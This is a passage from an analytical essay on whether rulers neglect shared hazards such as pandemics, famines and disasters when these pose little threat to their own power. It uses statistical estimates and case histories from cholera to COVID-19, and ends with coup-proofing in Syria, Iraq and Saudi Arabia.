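e<sup>0.0719 × ln(10,001)</sup> ≈ 1.94,

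so it nearly doubles. In the smallest coalitions, the same deaths raise the risk by only 8 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Age and slower economic growth are greater dangers to autocrats. In the same model, being ten years older raises an autocrat's risk of losing office by almost 50 percent, and a fall of five percentage points in economic growth raises it by about 23 percent. Growth makes almost no difference to democratic leaders' risk. A pandemic that closed workplaces might therefore threaten an autocrat more through the recession than through the deaths.

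The estimated difference between the two kinds of system in the effect of deaths is 0.0637, with a standard error of 0.050, so it could easily be due to chance. The estimate for autocracies is also imprecise. Within its 95 percent range, 10,000 deaths could cut an autocrat's risk of losing office by almost half or double it. Dictatorships often conceal deaths, and random errors in the death counts would make the effect of deaths look smaller than it is. Dictatorships may also report only their worst disasters, which would make each disaster look more dangerous to the ruler than it is. Quiroz Flores and Smith get similar results from earthquakes alone, which are harder to hide, although governments can still lie about the death toll.

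Other evidence supports only part of the pattern. *Natural Disasters and Government Turnover* (Ahlerup 2013) covers 212 competitive elections for the head of government in 58 countries between 1976 and 2007. The ideology of the ruling party changed in 46 percent of elections after an earthquake or similar disaster, and in 32 percent of the others. The 14-point gap is based on only about 35 elections with such a disaster. After controlling for lasting differences between countries, Ahlerup finds that disasters make a change of government more likely, but not in highly democratic countries. The link also disappears when he adds countries without direct elections for the executive, which suggests that disasters weren't causing turnover through coups. He finds no effect for biological disasters, which include epidemics.

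Floods also increased turnover through elections and term limits between 1950 and 2010 but had no significant effect on coups or revolutions, according to weather records matched to leaders' exits. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that disasters endanger autocrats by bringing rebels together.

A disaster can even strengthen a ruler. IGCC, a research institute of the University of California, reports in *Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test* that natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, mainly because governments take emergency powers that are hard to reverse.

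### Famine, newspapers and institutions

Sen argued that a free press gives a government information about famine as well as putting pressure on it, and he illustrated this by comparing India with China. Between 1959 and 1961, after Mao Zedong's government forced peasants into communes and took too much of their grain, famine killed close to 30 million people by the estimate Sen used. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests, and Sen reports that the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. No newspaper or opposition party could correct this error. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959 and lost his post, but Mao remained party chairman until he died in 1976.

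India has been less successful against ordinary hunger than against famine. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that because India's normal death rate was so much higher than China's, India had as many extra deaths every eight years as the Chinese famine had caused. Newspapers and opposition parties can easily embarrass a government over a famine, but chronic malnutrition rarely makes the news. If a free press protects people mainly against sudden and visible harm, it may do little to make governments prepare for a pandemic that hasn't started.

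Bangladesh and Malawi are disputed cases, as Bihar is. Bangladesh had an elected government in 1974, when a famine killed at least 26,000 people by the official count and perhaps more than a million. In Malawi, hundreds or possibly thousands of people starved in 2002 under an elected president. Sen's defenders can reply that these were not functioning democracies, or that Malawi's famine was not substantial. These replies are reasonable, but if famine itself is treated as evidence that a democracy was not functioning, no case could count against Sen's claim.

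Famine has sometimes contributed to a ruler's fall even without elections. Soldiers deposed Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia in 1974, after his government had hidden a famine in the north that helped discredit him. The military regime that replaced him presided over a much worse famine between 1983 and 1985, but its leader stayed in power until rebels defeated him in 1991. Both rulers also faced other grievances, so neither case shows how much the famine mattered.

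In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested the role of newspapers by comparing how 16 Indian states responded to crop failures and floods between 1958 and 1992. The states share a national constitution but differ in what people read. When food production fell by 10 percent, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed about 1 percent more public food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed about 2.3 percent more. The link came from newspapers in local languages, which poorer voters were more likely to read. Governments also did more where elections were closer.

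States with many newspaper readers may differ in other ways that make their governments more responsive, although Besley and Burgess found that richer states did not respond better. Their study supports Sen's mechanism more directly than a comparison of India with China can. But it measures relief, and a state government can get good press coverage for handing out grain even if it did nothing to prevent the shortage.

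Matthew Kahn compared disaster deaths across 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005). Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths. Countries with better institutions, including more democratic ones, also lost fewer people. Democracies tend to be richer and more competently administered, so it is difficult to say how much of the difference comes from accountability.

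Quiroz Flores and Smith also report that fewer people die in disasters where coalitions are large. But the size of the estimated difference depends on a country's income and population. For a country that is average in both, deaths are almost the same with the smallest coalition as with the largest. At an income of $11,000 a person, countries with the largest coalitions have nearly 30 percent fewer deaths than those with the smallest. Doubling income reduces deaths by about 12 percent in countries with the largest coalitions and has no detectable effect in those with the smallest. Democracy seems to help mainly where the government can afford protection, as we would expect if both incentives and state capacity matter.

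Rulers may also protect the public when their own supporters are exposed. Quiroz Flores (2015) counted countries' sea-level stations, which give some warning of tsunamis and storm surges. Leaders with large coalitions installed more stations. Leaders of every kind also installed more when their capital was near the coast, where the ruling group would be in danger too.

### COVID-19 deaths and false reports

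The pandemic hit nearly every country within a few months, so it should offer a better comparison than earthquakes or local famines. Autocracies reported fewer deaths per person than democracies, which at first suggested they had done well, but governments supplied those figures and some had reason to falsify them.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by using *excess mortality*, the number of deaths from all causes above what earlier years would predict. This measure includes COVID-19 deaths that a government recorded as pneumonia. The World Health Organization estimates 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, while countries had reported 5.4 million deaths from the virus.

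Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak collected death records from 103 countries and territories for *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021). Many countries had counted their COVID-19 deaths accurately, but Russia, Nicaragua and Uzbekistan had missed or hidden most of theirs, and Tajikistan had about a hundred times as many excess deaths as it reported. In *Does 'data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* (2022), Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper found that the gap between excess and reported deaths was larger in more autocratic countries. Vageesh Jain, Jonathan Clarke and Thomas Beaney (2022) found that countries that scored higher for democracy had lower excess mortality.

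That finding is uncertain because almost half of the world's countries, most of them poor, lacked national death records good enough for the World Health Organization to use. A comparison of the rest may be a poor guide to the worst-governed autocracies. The result also depends on the period covered. China kept deaths very low until it abandoned its strict controls in December 2022. It then reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in five weeks, while a study in *JAMA Network Open* estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in two months. Even with those deaths included, China lost a smaller share of its population than the United States did.

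Death rates also varied greatly among democracies. Peru and Mexico were among the worst-hit countries in Karlinsky and Kobak's data, while Australia and New Zealand had fewer deaths than in a normal year. A comparison of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (2022) found that trust in government, trust between people and low corruption were associated with fewer infections, while official scores for pandemic preparedness were not. The evidence suggests that autocracies had no clear advantage once hidden deaths are counted, and that democracy alone did not protect people either.

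### How likely is a disaster to cost a ruler office?

The table uses Quiroz Flores and Smith's estimates to show roughly how much a single disaster would add to a leader's chance of removal. It assumes that in an ordinary year a democratic leader has a 25 percent chance of leaving office and an autocrat has a 10 percent chance. The democratic figure is higher because democratic leaders usually leave sooner.

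| People killed | Added chance that a democratic leader loses office that year | Added chance that an autocrat does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 points | 0.8 points |
| 10,000 | 17 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000,000 | 28 points | 1.5 points |

The bottom row goes far beyond most of the disasters in the data. Using a logarithmic scale also means assuming that each tenfold increase in deaths multiplies the risk by the same amount. A pandemic might raise the risk by more than that, because it reaches every district and damages the economy, or by less, because voters can see that other countries are suffering too, and many governments became more popular in the first months of 2020.

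For a pandemic as bad as COVID-19, a leader's chance of removal seems plausibly 10 to 30 percent in a democracy, and more likely near the upper end if an election is close. In an autocracy, the range is about zero to 10 percent, though allowing for the recession and the imprecise estimate of the effect of deaths could raise the figure to 15 percent or more. In Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko dismissed the danger of the virus, faced enormous protests after a disputed election in 2020, and stayed in power. These ranges are judgements, and errors in the estimates could make them overlap. The chance that a pandemic brings down an autocratic regime, rather than just its leader, is probably about half as large, because Geddes and colleagues found that fewer than half of leadership changes in autocracies end the regime.

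The earlier example of a ruler choosing between programmes used a figure of 0.2, which is therefore reasonable for a democracy but too high for most autocracies. About half of open coup attempts remove the ruler by Powell and Thyne's count, a rate well above either range.

The gap widens further because severe pandemics are rare. If a pandemic like COVID-19 has a 1 percent chance of starting in any year and a 5 percent chance of removing an autocrat if it does, it adds 0.05 percentage points to the autocrat's yearly risk of losing office. Coups add between 2 and 4 points in an average country, at least 40 times as much. An autocrat who cares only about staying in office should therefore spend very little time on pandemics.

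No western European government has fallen to a coup since the mid-1970s, so a pandemic is probably a greater threat than a coup to a prime minister in an established democracy. If a pandemic had a 20 percent chance of removing the prime minister, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk of losing office. But that risk is already roughly 25 percent, mostly because of elections, scandals and party rivals. Even if a pandemic were certain to remove the prime minister, making one impossible would lower the annual risk by only one percentage point.

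## Case histories of pandemics and other shared hazards

By these estimates, few rulers have much personal reason to prevent a pandemic. Case histories can help show whether they behaved accordingly, because letters, minutes and inquiry reports often show what officials knew before people died and what they did about it.

### Cholera and the Sanitary Conferences

Cholera spread across Europe around 1830 and came back in several waves. Doctors could see that it moved along trade routes, but some thought people passed it to each other while others blamed foul air. It killed mostly poor people. The main defence was quarantine, which held ships in port for days or weeks, so the cost fell on merchants and shipowners.

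In 1838 France proposed a congress to agree on common quarantine rules. According to *Correspondence Respecting the Quarantine Laws. Presented to Parliament*, an 1846 review of the official papers, Britain accepted at once, while Austria accepted in principle and then raised difficulties. When Britain revived the idea in 1843, Austria replied that a congress would be premature without more medical information.

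The first International Sanitary Conference finally opened in Paris in 1851, and by then Britain had become the main obstacle. According to *Adrien Proust*, a study of a French doctor who attended several later conferences, Britain and Austria argued that quarantine was useless because cholera spread through the atmosphere and affected only people who were poor or already ill. Few governments ratified the convention the delegates drafted, and the meetings between 1859 and 1874 achieved little.

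The German scientist Robert Koch identified the cholera bacterium in the early 1880s. At the Rome conference of 1885, British delegates still blocked any discussion of the disease's cause and denied that ships might carry it from India to Europe. Britain ruled India and owned most of the ships that used the Suez Canal, so it would have lost the most from delays there.

Governments finally agreed on a convention that took effect at Venice in 1892 and dealt only with traffic through Suez. *The past and present of pandemic management* describes how the delegates turned to bacteriological tests, steam sterilisation and medical inspections to rely less on quarantine and keep trade moving. Further conferences followed in 1893 and 1894. In 1896 two sailors from Bombay died of plague on a ship in London, and within months European officials had called a conference about plague, according to *The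 Third Plague Pandemic in Europe*. Later agreements also took effect slowly, and Richards complains in *The Port Health Service* that governments always took years to ratify them.

Scientific doubt explains part of the forty-year delay. But Britain kept resisting after Koch's discovery, and gave way once inspection offered a cheaper alternative to holding ships. No government at these meetings had much reason to fear that cholera would remove it from power, which is consistent with the claim. Yet Britain cared enough about cholera to spend heavily on sewers and clean water at home, where the last large epidemic was in 1866, even though it opposed a measure that put the cost on its shipping.

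### Hamburg's drinking water

In 1892 Hamburg was a self-governing city within the German Empire. A senate of merchants and lawyers, who held their seats for life, ran it together with an assembly that most residents could not vote for. In *Death in Hamburg* (1987), the historian Richard Evans describes how the city pumped its drinking water from the river Elbe without filtering it. Engineers had known for decades how to clean river water with sand filters, and the neighbouring town of Altona already used them. Hamburg's politicians argued for years about who should pay for a filtration plant, property owners resisted, and the city started building one only shortly before the 1892 cholera epidemic.

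Doctors in Hamburg saw suspicious cases in mid-August 1892. Officials waited for conclusive tests and took about a week to admit that the city had cholera. Ships kept leaving the port in the meantime, and an announcement would have led other countries to turn them away. Cholera killed about 8,600 people, roughly 13 in every thousand residents, mostly within six weeks. In Altona, which took its water from the same river downstream of Hamburg's sewers, about 2 in every thousand died. At Altona's rate, Hamburg would have had about 7,000 fewer deaths.

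In Hamburg's cholera epidemic of 1892, the poor died at much higher rates than the rich. The city's senators kept their seats, but they hurried to finish the water filtration plant, which opened in 1893. In 1896 the city gave the vote to some better-paid workers.

Under the test Δp × L > C, Hamburg neglected its water supply. Free riding between countries can't explain this, because nearly all the benefit of clean water would have stayed in the city. Hamburg's rulers would have paid for a filtration plant but were less likely than other residents to die without one. Mistaken science also contributed. Some of the city's medical officials expected little from filters because they followed Max von Pettenkofer, a Munich professor who thought cholera depended on local soil conditions.

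### SARS and the first weeks of COVID-19

SARS, a disease caused by a new coronavirus, appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. By January, provincial health officials knew that an unusual pneumonia was spreading and infecting hospital staff. Chinese rules made such information a state secret until the health ministry released it, so hospitals elsewhere had no warning. The province made a short public statement in February, but officials then said little while new national leaders took office in March.

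In early April 2003, China's health minister announced that Beijing had a dozen SARS cases and that the disease was under control. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then told journalists that a single military hospital in Beijing had about 60. On 20 April the leadership dismissed the minister and the city's mayor and raised Beijing's official count about ninefold. It isolated thousands of people and built a hospital in about a week, and the outbreak was over by July. *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), records 774 deaths among 8,096 known SARS cases worldwide.

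China then built an online system that let hospitals report dangerous infections directly to the national disease agency. But when doctors in Wuhan noticed a new pneumonia in December 2019, hospitals deferred to local officials, who held information back. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues. The city disclosed the outbreak on 31 December but reported no new cases for more than a week in January, during the annual meetings of the city and provincial legislatures. The national government confirmed on 20 January that people were infecting each other, and closed off Wuhan three days later. Shengjie Lai and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2020, estimated that the same measures would have reduced the number of cases in China by the end of February by about two-thirds if taken one week earlier, and by 95 percent if taken three weeks earlier.

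A government that could close off a city of 11 million people could also have published a case count, so a lack of state capacity can't explain these delays. Local officials depended on their superiors for promotion and had reason to hide bad news, especially during political meetings. This fits the prediction that moderately insecure rulers suppress the most, but only if we apply it to local officials, because the Communist Party as a whole faced no rival. China also seems to have learned something from SARS, since local officials concealed the new outbreak for about three weeks, compared with about three months in 2003.

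### British preparedness

Britain had prepared seriously for an influenza pandemic. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concludes that this was "the wrong pandemic". Officials considered influenza one of the gravest risks to the country, and the health department spent over £400 million on the antiviral drug Tamiflu between 2006 and 2013. For any other new infectious disease, the government's 2017 public risk register put the plausible toll at up to 100 deaths. By June 2023, the official count of deaths involving COVID-19 was more than 225,000.

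Ministers and officials also let the influenza work lapse. In October 2016 the government rehearsed its response in Exercise Cygnus, which revealed serious gaps. A Pandemic Flu Readiness Board was supposed to fix them by early 2018. Ministers postponed the deadline by a year, and the board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when much of the civil service was planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union. It next met on 23 January 2020, the day China closed off Wuhan.

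The health department had looked into how East Asian countries quarantined people, but it shelved that work in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise". Warnings also failed to reach the people who would have to act on them. Mark Lloyd, who led the Local Government Association, told the Inquiry that only 8 of the 42 local emergency forums took part in Cygnus. His association did not learn until 2022 about Exercise Alice, a 2016 rehearsal for an outbreak of a different coronavirus. He said knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local plans.

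The Inquiry's later reports describe the results. The health service had few spare beds and many vacant posts when the pandemic began, according to The Irish Times' *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2026). UKNIP's *Covid Inquiry finds billions wasted on PPE as NHS entered pandemic unprepared* reports that only about a third of the face masks in England's emergency stockpile were usable, and that the government then wasted almost £10 billion of the £14.9 billion it spent on protective equipment. Marsden (2026) writes in *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* that care homes were an "afterthought" at the start.

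The government also reacted slowly once the danger was clear. Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month" in her statement on the second report, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. The BMA, the doctors' union, notes that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a meeting of COBRA, the government's emergency committee, until 2 March. Hallett cites evidence that a lockdown one week before 23 March would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. This estimate comes from modelling, and people might have behaved differently under an earlier lockdown. But a week mattered a great deal, since infections quadruple in a week if they double every three and a half days.

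Hallett blames groupthink among advisers, confusing lines of responsibility and politicians' temptation to deal with immediate problems. All three could have happened even if ministers were not protecting their jobs. The year without meetings fits better with the claim that governments put threats to their own power first, since Brexit was far more likely than a pandemic to bring down the government in 2019. But Brexit also had a deadline, and officials may have put it first for that reason.

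### Smallpox

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, although a vaccine had existed since 1796. By the 1960s, Europe and North America had eliminated the disease, and nearly all its victims lived in poor countries. The United States and the Soviet Union helped to eradicate it even though the countries still affected had no say over who governed either superpower.

The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1958, and the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal the next year but gave it little money. In 1966 its member states approved a larger programme by a margin of only two votes. Besides vaccinating whole populations, health workers then began to search for outbreaks and vaccinate everyone near each case, which stopped the virus with far fewer doses. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The intensified campaign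 cost about $300 million, and the countries that still had smallpox paid about two-thirds of it.

Scott Barrett's weakest-link argument explains much of rich countries' support for smallpox eradication, since they could stop vaccinating their own people only once the disease was gone everywhere. Cold War prestige probably helped too. No leader in a rich country faced a serious risk of losing office over smallpox, so the campaign counts against the claim that governments put threats to their own power ahead of shared risks. But it is a limited counterexample, because smallpox was killing people every year, and a government that will pay to end a visible disease may not prepare for one that doesn't yet exist.

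### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The damage, mainly skin cancers and poorer harvests, would spread over the whole world and many decades. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when the warning was still largely theoretical.

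In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of the main CFCs. They agreed in 1990 to phase out these chemicals and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States whatever other countries did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying with the Montreal Protocol would cost about $21 billion. It valued the benefit to Americans, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, at $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if every country complied. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. The protocol also discouraged free riding by restricting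 trade with countries that stayed out.

The agency's figures are enough to explain President Reagan's decision, though some people have wondered whether the skin cancers he had removed in 1985 and 1987 influenced him. Governments had no reason to think that a thinner ozone layer would threaten their power, but they acted before most of the harm had occurred.

### Asteroids

An asteroid more than a kilometre across hits the Earth perhaps once in 500,000 years. An impact could kill people anywhere, but the risk has never threatened a politician's career. Scientists took the danger more seriously after 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an impact had killed off the dinosaurs.

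In 1998 NASA, urged by Congress, set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids of that size within ten years. It reached the target a few years late, at a cost of about $4 million a year. We can apply the test for neglect to this programme. If such an impact happens once every 500,000 years and would kill one American in ten, or 33 million people, the expected loss is 66 lives a year. At $7 million a life, this is worth $462 million. The search therefore pays for itself if finding the asteroids lowers the risk by just under 1 percent. It can lower the risk because finding an asteroid gives decades in which to try to deflect it.

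In 2005 Congress asked NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres by 2020. This was harder and more expensive than searching only for larger asteroids, and by the deadline NASA had found fewer than half of all those in this size range. In 2022 NASA tested a defence by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid, which changed the asteroid's orbit. The mission cost about $325 million.

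Availability, the tendency to judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, explains some of the attention governments have paid to asteroids and comets, while self-protection explains none of it. Interest grew after a comet broke up and struck Jupiter in 1994, and spending rose after a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people. NASA also had astronomers who wanted to do the work, which supports the explanation based on agencies. Politicians approved a cheap programme that a group of experts had persistently backed, and were slower to fund an expensive one.

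### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of an influenza virus that resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Tests showed the virus had infected other recruits. A new pandemic could have reached anyone in the country. In their 1978 official history of the episode, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg report that experts privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent.

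President Gerald Ford announced on 24 March 1976 that the government would try to vaccinate every American against swine flu, and asked Congress for $135 million. It was an election year, and he had lost a primary to Ronald Reagan the day before. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers, so in August Congress made the government liable for injuries. Vaccination began in October. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated by 16 December, when officials suspended the programme because some had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, or a little over 400 in total.

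The decision looks better if we judge it by what people knew in March. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans and vaccination would have prevented half the deaths. Even at a 2 percent chance of a pandemic, the programme would have saved an expected 1,000 lives, for $135,000 each. But Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism is still valid. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it, and waited for signs that the virus was spreading before injecting anyone.

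Ford lost the election in November, but there is little reason to think the vaccine decided it, since most of the paralysis cases became public afterwards. The person most clearly punished was David Sencer, the director of the federal disease agency, who had recommended the programme and lost his job early in 1977. Later officials could reasonably have concluded that a false alarm would damage their careers more than a slow response.

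France had a similar experience in 2009, when the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses against another swine flu. Fewer than a tenth of the population took the vaccine, the pandemic was mild, and critics mocked her for years. The state's stock of surgical masks then shrank from about a billion to little more than 100 million by early 2020. Budget pressure and changes in responsibility for the stock contributed, so the ridicule can't explain the whole decline.

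### What early action has in common

The successes were mostly cheap and relied on a known technical fix, and several needed agreement from only a few companies or agencies. But some of the failures had the same advantages.

| Measure | Cheap for governments? | Known technical fix? | Few parties to persuade? | Cost to the people deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International cholera rules | Yes | Only from the 1880s | No | Delays to British shipping |
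| Filtering Hamburg's water | No | Yes | Yes | Higher taxes on property |
| Prompt reports of SARS and COVID-19 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible loss of their posts |
| British capacity to test and trace | No | Yes | Yes | Less money for other programmes |
| Smallpox eradication | Yes | Yes | No | Low |
| Phasing out CFCs | Yes | Partly | Yes | Low |
| Finding large asteroids | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
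| Swine flu vaccination in 1976 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low, as far as they could tell |

Prompt reporting in Wuhan would have cost almost nothing, required no new technology and depended on only a few officials, who held back because honesty could have ended their careers. By contrast, Britain agreed to the Venice convention when new methods lowered the cost to its trade. In these eight cases, how much the decision-makers stood to lose distinguishes early from late action better than the other columns do.

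This supports a weaker version of the claim. Governments will sometimes protect the public from dangers that can't unseat them, as long as the protection requires little sacrifice from the decision-makers. They seem least reliable when prevention would hurt their own position or that of their main supporters. Since this pattern comes from only eight cases, it needs testing on others.

### Treaties and laboratories since COVID-19

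In December 2021 WHO members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and in May 2025 they adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement. They left the hardest question for an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing, a system under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get a fair share of the vaccines and drugs developed from them.

According to Mondaq's *The Pathogen Access And Benefit Sharing (PABS) Impasse*, governments split off the annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing to prevent one dispute from blocking the whole pandemic agreement. But this has only postponed the problem, because they can't sign and ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, as a WHO statement reprinted in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains.

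Poorer countries want binding guarantees because they have supplied samples before and then been unable to afford the resulting vaccines. Richer countries want scientists to have anonymous access to the sequences. Anonymity would make it hard to hold users to any promise, as Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* points out. The negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026 and again failed to agree in July. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for an advocacy group that supports developing countries, reports that in September they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover. After another meeting in November, governments were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

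As in 1851, governments largely accept that the danger is real but disagree about who should pay. *International health work the beginnings* (2011) traces international health cooperation to the conflict between growing trade and the infections that came with it. The current talks have moved much faster than the Sanitary Conferences, but the agreement is not in force and so does not protect anyone.

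The United States has left the talks and the WHO. President Trump ordered the withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. His order accused the WHO of mishandling COVID-19 and of demanding unfairly large payments. He had first tried to leave in July 2020, when his own handling of the pandemic was an election issue. Instead of preventing the next pandemic, a ruler who might lose office over the current one can try to blame somebody else, which is easier and works faster.

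Britain has done more to act on its experience. It held a large pandemic exercise in autumn 2025. The government also tracks its progress on the Inquiry's proposals in the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), which it was still updating in November 2026. A better test than the exercise will be whether this work continues when another crisis competes for officials' time.

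Governments have also tried to control gain-of-function research, in which scientists can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The US government acted early against this shared hazard, years before COVID-19. In October 2014, after a series of nonfatal accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped funding some experiments of this kind. It ended the pause in December 2017 and set up a special review for the riskiest proposals.

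The pandemic made gain-of-function research a partisan subject, because many people suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. American intelligence agencies have disagreed about whether it did. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader oversight policy, to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to start, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. He also ended funding for such work in China and other countries that he considered to have poor oversight. The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, and they missed the deadline.

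Restricting this research costs the treasury almost nothing, and most of the burden falls on a small number of scientists. Under Mancur Olson's theory, such a group should be good at defending itself, but these scientists have lost several times. Public suspicion about Wuhan probably matters more than their organisation. The restrictions are also incomplete, because a halt to federal funding doesn't stop a privately funded laboratory or one abroad.

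### Disasters that did not happen

Historians and inquiries mostly study disasters, which makes governments look worse than they are. Suppose a government faces 100 similar hazards, each with a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if neglected. It neglects 20 of them and guards properly against the other 80, which lowers their chance to 2 percent each. We would expect 4 disasters among the neglected hazards (20 × 0.2) and 1.6 among the guarded ones (80 × 0.02). About 71 percent of the disasters would follow neglect, so a historian who studied only the disasters would conclude that neglect was normal, even though the government neglected only a fifth of the hazards.

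Altona's water filters probably saved more than a thousand lives in the 1892 cholera epidemic, but people remember the town mainly as a comparison for Hamburg. An outbreak that a health inspector stops at five cases may leave only a file in a local archive.

The record is uneven between countries too. The UK inquiry had cost £204 million by March 2026 and could compel ministers to give evidence under oath. China has held no public inquiry with comparable powers. We therefore know that a British committee skipped its meetings, but know much less about what senior Chinese officials said to each other in January 2020. A comparison based on published evidence could make an open government seem more negligent than a secretive one.

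The famous successes have the opposite bias. People remember the efforts to eradicate smallpox and protect the ozone layer because they worked. The WHO also began trying to eradicate malaria in 1955 and abandoned the goal in 1969. Including that campaign would make international action look less dependable.

Researchers could reduce both biases by choosing cases before they know the outcome. National risk registers make this possible because they list hazards years in advance. For example, researchers could take every hazard in a 2008 register and find out what the government had done about each by 2018, whether or not a disaster followed.

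## Case histories of plots, coups and uprisings

Governments publish registers of risks such as floods and epidemics, but not of the officers their rulers distrust, so historians have to infer that distrust from where rulers station troops, whom they promote and what they forbid people to say. Some rulers spent decades guarding against coups, which fits the claim that rulers pay close attention to threats to their own power, but others promoted the men who overthrew them.

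### Coup-proofing in three Arab states

Between 1949 and 1980 there were 55 coup attempts in Arab states, and about half succeeded. Syria had fifteen successful coups by 1970. That year Hafez al-Asad took power there, and in 1979 Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq. Both were still in office when *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) compared how they and the Saudi royal family had protected themselves.

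All three regimes gave the posts most useful to a plotter to people with special ties to the ruler. Each also built a second army, had several security agencies watch the soldiers and each other, and paid generously for these measures. More surprisingly, they trained their regular officers well in technical skills. Quinlivan reasons that skilled officers understand how much force a coup would need, so they try to recruit more conspirators, and each recruit makes discovery more likely.

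A ruler's own community is rarely large enough to do everything. Asad's religious minority, the Alawites, made up 12 percent of Syrians, and men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4 percent of the population. If every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, they would have numbered

1,000 × 0.12 × 0.114 ≈ 13.7

for every 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, while Northern Ireland needed as many as 20 members of the security forces per 1,000 during its conflict. The Alawites could therefore just about police the country, but they couldn't also fill a large army. Asad needed other Syrians as soldiers, and then needed protection from them.

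The parallel forces provided this protection. The table shows their size in 1998. A division has roughly 10,000 soldiers or more, and a brigade has a few thousand.

| Country | Regular army | Parallel forces | Where the parallel forces found loyal men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 9 brigades | National Guard (8 brigades) and a royal guard regiment | Tribes that had stood by the kingdom's founder |
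| Iraq | 18 divisions | Republican Guard (6 divisions), Special Republican Guard (4 brigades) and special forces (2 brigades) | At first, members of the ruling Baath Party and men from Saddam's home town, Tikrit |
| Syria | 9 divisions | Republican Guard and Special Forces (1 division each) | Alawites and commanders with personal ties to Asad |

A parallel force only has to stop disloyal units near the capital, not defeat the whole army, because a coup depends on speed. The Saudis stationed the regular army near the borders and put National Guard garrisons between it and Riyadh.

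Iraq began using several security agencies after June 1973, when Nazim Kzar, the head of its only one, nearly carried out a coup. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein formed the Special Republican Guard to protect himself from other forces, including the ordinary Republican Guard.

In Syria, Asad's brother Rifaat commanded the largest force in Damascus. Asad fell seriously ill in late 1983 and began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to succeed him. Asad brought units loyal to him into the city, and the two sides faced each other for about five weeks in early 1984, until the brothers met and Rifaat backed down. Asad later sent him abroad and reduced his force.

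Coup attempts became much rarer in Iraq and Syria, but Quinlivan chose regimes that had survived, so his study can't show how often the same precautions against coups fail. Coups had also lost some of their appeal across the Arab world by 1980, after military governments lost wars and failed to solve their countries' problems.

### The cost to armies and civilians

Coup-proofing can weaken a country's defences against foreign enemies. Egypt and Syria each received several hundred modern Soviet tanks just before they attacked Israel in October 1973. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack, but Syria gave them to its guards and to divisions it held back, so its first assault used older tanks. The guards later fought as a single brigade in a battle between whole divisions and lost many of their new tanks in one attack. This weakening isn't inevitable, since Saudi Arabia routinely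 gives its best equipment to regular units at the front.

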